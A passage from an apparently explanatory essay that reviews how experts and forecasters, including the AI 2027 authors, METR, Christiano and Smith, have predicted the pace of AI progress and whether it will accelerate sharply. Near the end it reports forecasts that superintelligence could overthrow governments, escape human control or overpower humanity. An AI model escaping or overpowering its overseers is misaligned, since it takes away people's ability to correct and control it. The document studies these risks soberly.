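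These figures are evidence against the claim that AI is already transforming the whole economy, but much weaker evidence about whether there is a knee in capability. Time horizons began growing faster around 2024, and progress at Anthropic probably sped up again in late 2025, while national productivity stayed within its ordinary range. So, at least over a year or two, AI capability can improve faster without a matching change in national productivity.

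Flat figures also can't rule out an economic turn a few years ahead. In the earlier example, where AI output triples every year, AI adds only about 0.9 percentage points to growth in the year ending four years before the first one-year doubling begins. If AI output grows tenfold every year, it adds about 0.1 points in the year ending just two years before that doubling begins. Recessions and building booms regularly move growth by more than that. In both cases, the trend would show up much earlier in AI's own output, if statisticians could separate that output from everything else.

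## What have forecasters predicted, and how have they done?

Capability charts and economic statistics can't show whether AI progress is about to speed up sharply, so people often ask what experts expect. Researchers have polled experts about human-level AI for more than fifty years. Nearly all the polls were about when it would arrive, and only a few covered how fast AI would improve afterward.

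### What researchers expected after human-level AI

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 with a direct question about speed. Respondents were asked to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then estimated how likely it was that, within two years of that and within thirty, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The table gives the median answers.

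| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

People who went to conferences on general AI expected the fastest climb, but even they thought a two-year climb unlikely. They gave 72 of the 170 answers, which pulls the overall median toward their view. The question was only about speed, so the answers don't show whether respondents expected human-level AI to arrive gradually or in a jump.

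AI Impacts began its own surveys of AI researchers in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent to the first survey saw a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would "dramatically increase" within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Only 29 percent of respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was more than 60 percent likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it was 40 percent likely or less. The two sets of answers are compatible, since progress can increase dramatically over thirty years without an explosion, but quoting only one set can make the same researchers look like believers or skeptics.

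Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and opinion about dates has changed a lot since then, so they now mainly show what people used to think. Müller and Bostrom published results from a 2006 conference where 50 of 123 participants said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would take more than half a century. Sarma and colleagues report that the estimated wait for general AI on the forecasting site Metaculus has fallen from about fifty years to about five, counting from 2025.

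*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. The respondents' median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year.

The wording of a question can change forecasts as much as a year of new developments can. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents when the chance would reach 50 percent, and the other half what the chance would be by certain years. Answers to the first version implied a wait of 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34.

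### Mathematics came early

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. The researchers gave even odds that AI could solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050, but it took only three. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who was amazed that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November 2026 a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude.

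This was a large error in timing, but it is weaker evidence about whether progress was abrupt, because AI had been getting better at mathematics for several years before then. Computers can also check answers in mathematics, so forecasts for other work may not be as far off. The same researchers expected AI to need 17 years to install the electrical wiring in a new house, and it is too early to know whether they were too cautious.

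In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed to bet on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky above 16 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for gold.

Yudkowsky won, but both men had thought the result unlikely. Because he gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor him by about two to one, which is a modest shift. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the contest's hardest problem at about 4 percent, and neither system solved it. The bet was about a date, so it bears on abruptness only indirectly. Christiano gave a low probability because he expected progress to stay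 close to existing trends, and those trends turned out to be steeper than he thought.

### AI 2027 and its authors

The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It forecasts both the dates and the speed of AI progress. In the scenario, AI learns to do the work of an AI company's programmers, then that of its researchers, and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027.

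The title *AI 2027* suggests more confidence about the year than the team had. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. They kept 2027 because he still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecaster also gives some weight to dates far in the future.

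AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its authors' earlier median forecasts for when general AI will arrive. In recent years they have defined general AI as AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The table shows some of the forecasts by Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
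|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the forecast had slipped by about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. The AI Futures Project objected that such articles compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the output of a new model at its median settings, and that they mistook Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's. Still, both men's median forecasts moved later by more than two years in the nine months after the original forecast came out.

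In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then brought forward their forecasts for the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that the time horizons METR measures were growing faster than he had assumed. Another was Claude Opus 4.6, which impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

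Kokotajlo's dates moved by a year or more on a few months of data. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but shifts this large suggest that the evidence does not constrain the date very tightly. The wide ranges in the forecasts also suggest this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives Lifland's median for the automated coder as January 2030, with a 10 percent chance that it arrives by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it arrives after October 2070.

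### Was the scenario right?

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from the fall of 2025, found that events were running only about a month behind the AI 2027 scenario, but acknowledged that the predictions for mid-2025 had been the easiest to verify. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and concluded that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

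The scenario's section on early 2026 is titled "Coding Automation", and programming was where AI agents took off. The scenario also put the best Chinese models about six months behind the leading American ones, while Epoch AI's index suggests a gap of about four months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also lists predictions that failed. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026, which has not happened, and the leading American companies are less secure than predicted. The update describes the forecast of how much attention the public would pay to AI as the biggest error, though it attributes this partly to the survey used to measure that attention.

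For the question of a knee, the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, because that speed-up makes the scenario's curve turn upward. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that an earlier self-assessment gave an overall score of 65 percent, but the speed-up had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. The overall score came mainly from measures such as benchmark results and data center construction. AI companies' revenue was at 80 percent of the predicted level and, according to a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, has since exceeded the prediction.

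Until the fall of 2026, *AI 2027* was accurate on trends that were already under way but did poorly on the knee of the curve. Naam, one of its critics, calls many of its predictions "stunningly accurate" but thinks it greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI will be able to handle.

### Forecasts of the speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher at Redwood Research, had seen reasonable arguments that 2025 might bring very fast progress, with time horizons reaching eight hours by August. He reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this had not happened. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days, roughly 50 percent faster than the historical pace of about 210 days. Several companies had completed much larger training runs than before, but none had produced a very large jump. This is evidence against a sudden shift, at least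 for that year.

Other forecasts concerned how much AI would speed up AI development. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicted that AI would make research engineering at the leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027, and that Anthropic's forecast of general AI would be clearly wrong by mid-2027. Those dates have not arrived. According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

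The AI Futures Project's August update shows how forecasters turn a speed-up in programming into a date for an automated coder. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. An automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested that the gain was doubling every three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027.

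Kokotajlo was encouraged that two other methods, based on revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date as this one. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing views.

The AI Futures Project then used METR's November report on Anthropic to estimate that AI alone was speeding up research by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', had implied less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group estimated that AI's contribution to research, which had been far behind the scenario, was now five months ahead of it.

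Much of that reversal came from new evidence about the same events, not from three months of progress. It also depends on METR's central estimate of 1.9, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI accounted for 80 percent of that smaller acceleration, as METR guessed for the larger one, the speed-up from AI alone would be about 1.3 times, the top of Greenblatt's range. So his forecast may have been much too low or almost right.

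As with mathematics, forecasters underestimated how far AI would get on large programming jobs that a computer can check easily and cheaply. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster says he had expected time horizons on such jobs to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

### The revisions of November 2026

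Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland's previous median had been around 2030. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028.

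They reached the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
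| Keep only those runs of the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The first method gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes no further acceleration. So the revision mostly changes the dates, moving the milestone closer because progress is now faster than the group had thought. What happens after the milestone depends more on the feedback loop. The group cites a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence takes about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

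Nearly all the methods also rely on METR's report and Anthropic's own figures, so if Anthropic is unusual, they will all be wrong in the same direction. The earliest date also depends on a small share of simulated futures from a model that had just failed badly, for reasons the group could not establish. The group kept only the futures in which the speed-up was already as large as METR's estimate. When it also required the simulations to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later.

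Paul Christiano's change of mind drew more attention because he had been the leading gradualist. He gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (thezvi, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). He thinks it would then probably escape human control.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster progress within a year or two, partly because of what AI has done in mathematics. He told an audience in Toronto that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than mathematicians had in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine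 learning is messier and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also putting far more money into automating it.

According to thezvi, this is close to the future Christiano might have described in 2016, apart from the timing. The mechanism does match, but the timing affects whether the takeoff meets Christiano's own definition of slow, which requires world output to double over four years before it first doubles in one. Output is nowhere near doubling in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output doubled within the following year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

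Ajeya Cotra of METR reacted similarly. Mother Jones quotes her as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, and she expects that systems produced by such a feedback loop could easily overpower humanity. But "naively" is an important qualification, since the extrapolation assumes that nothing gets in the way, and she also called for far more and better evidence. These forecasters also belong to a small community and don't form their opinions in isolation. Cotra and Christiano, for example, are married.

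Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, agreed with the direction of the revisions but thought some people had gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, though, barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks part of the revision was people catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. Because past observations are noisy and small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to very different dates, he advises people to prepare both for superintelligence in 2027 and for a 2029 that looks mostly normal.

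*AI #194*, from thezvi, also says how to judge these forecasts if 2027 passes uneventfully. The forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as the pollster Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016 after he gave Donald Trump a real chance. That is fair to someone who gave a one-in-three chance, but people who called 2027 *likely* should lose more, unless a deliberate slowdown intervenes.

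### Those who did not move

Naam still believed that OpenAI's and Google's records of everyday work show much less capable systems than the forecasts assume. Noahpinion mentions a similar argument by another writer, Theo Jaffee, that AI had not fully automated even small research tasks, according to OpenAI's data. Mother Jones quotes one skeptic of an intelligence explosion who said METR's published report "is missing too much" because Anthropic had removed the most important data.

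OpenAI gave the skeptics a better argument later in November, when it published richer data about its own research. On a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Its staff still valued AI highly, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. The result makes it harder to generalize from Anthropic's doubling to AI research as a whole, though it doesn't refute METR, since two companies can progress at different rates. The same article reports that critics also doubt whether the money and computing power behind recent progress will keep growing.

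Some people who expect an explosion don't expect it in 2027. In The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, Patel predicts that AI will be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On whether AI could destroy humanity, opponents disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about the present state of the technology. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy differ over how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. The dispute of November 2026 is also partly about facts, because only METR and Anthropic have seen the evidence that most influenced METR's conclusion.

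### How the public hears about it

Many people get their picture of the curve from Tim Urban's essay *The AI Revolution*, published on his blog Wait But Why in January 2015. It opens with a stick figure standing on a graph of human progress over time. The line is almost flat behind the figure and rises almost vertically just ahead. A second drawing leaves out the rise, because the figure cannot see the future, which lies to the right.

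The two drawings show people noticing exponential growth late, and they would fit any exponential at any date. But Urban then imagines an AI that takes decades to reach the level of a four-year-old and leaves humanity far behind 90 minutes later, which would require the growth rate itself to rise extremely rapidly. The drawings make this story feel natural but give no reason to believe it. Urban also reported Müller and Bostrom's finding that the median expert gave only a 10 percent chance to a transition within two years.

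Later writers have kept more closely to the argument that people notice exponential growth late. In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025), Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, compared skepticism about AI to the first weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility even though the case numbers already made it predictable. He extended METR's trend to predict that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Models reached that mark on METR's tasks by that spring, at a 50 percent success rate.

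This use of exponentials is better than Urban's because it specifies a measure and a date, but it can't show how long the trend will last. Epidemics also look exponential at first, then slow as fewer people are left to infect. People's difficulty with exponentials also doesn't show that growth will become faster than exponential, as an intelligence explosion requires.

In a November 2026 essay on Noahpinion, Noah Smith argues that the question matters less than it seems, for two main reasons. First, if some level of ability triggers an explosion, halving the pace of AI only delays it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. He doesn't believe that governments could stop AI completely, or that research on controlling it could keep up with an explosion. Second, rapid progress without an explosion may look much the same. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving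 problems no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody counts that as an explosion.

Smith also doubts that the economy will follow the curve of AI ability. A technology usually becomes worth adopting in an industry once it passes some threshold of usefulness. Productivity there then rises quickly until the change is complete. He cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines, and calls the result a lot of "little local Singularities". In an earlier essay on his blog, Noahpinion, he observed that people still commute to work, sit in front of computers and collect their paychecks, even though very capable AI has arrived.

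Smith argues that steady progress is enough to make AI superhuman at most things, without a jump or an acceleration in its abilities. In his account, the sharp turns happen in one industry after another as each finds AI worth adopting. That fits the evidence on how people use AI so far. His argument that the explosion debate has little practical importance is less convincing. Christiano wants to use the two to five years that Smith dismisses to make AI companies secure and find out how to control their systems. Steady and accelerating progress may look alike today, but a time horizon that doubles every four months leaves much more time to react than one whose doublings shrink to weeks.
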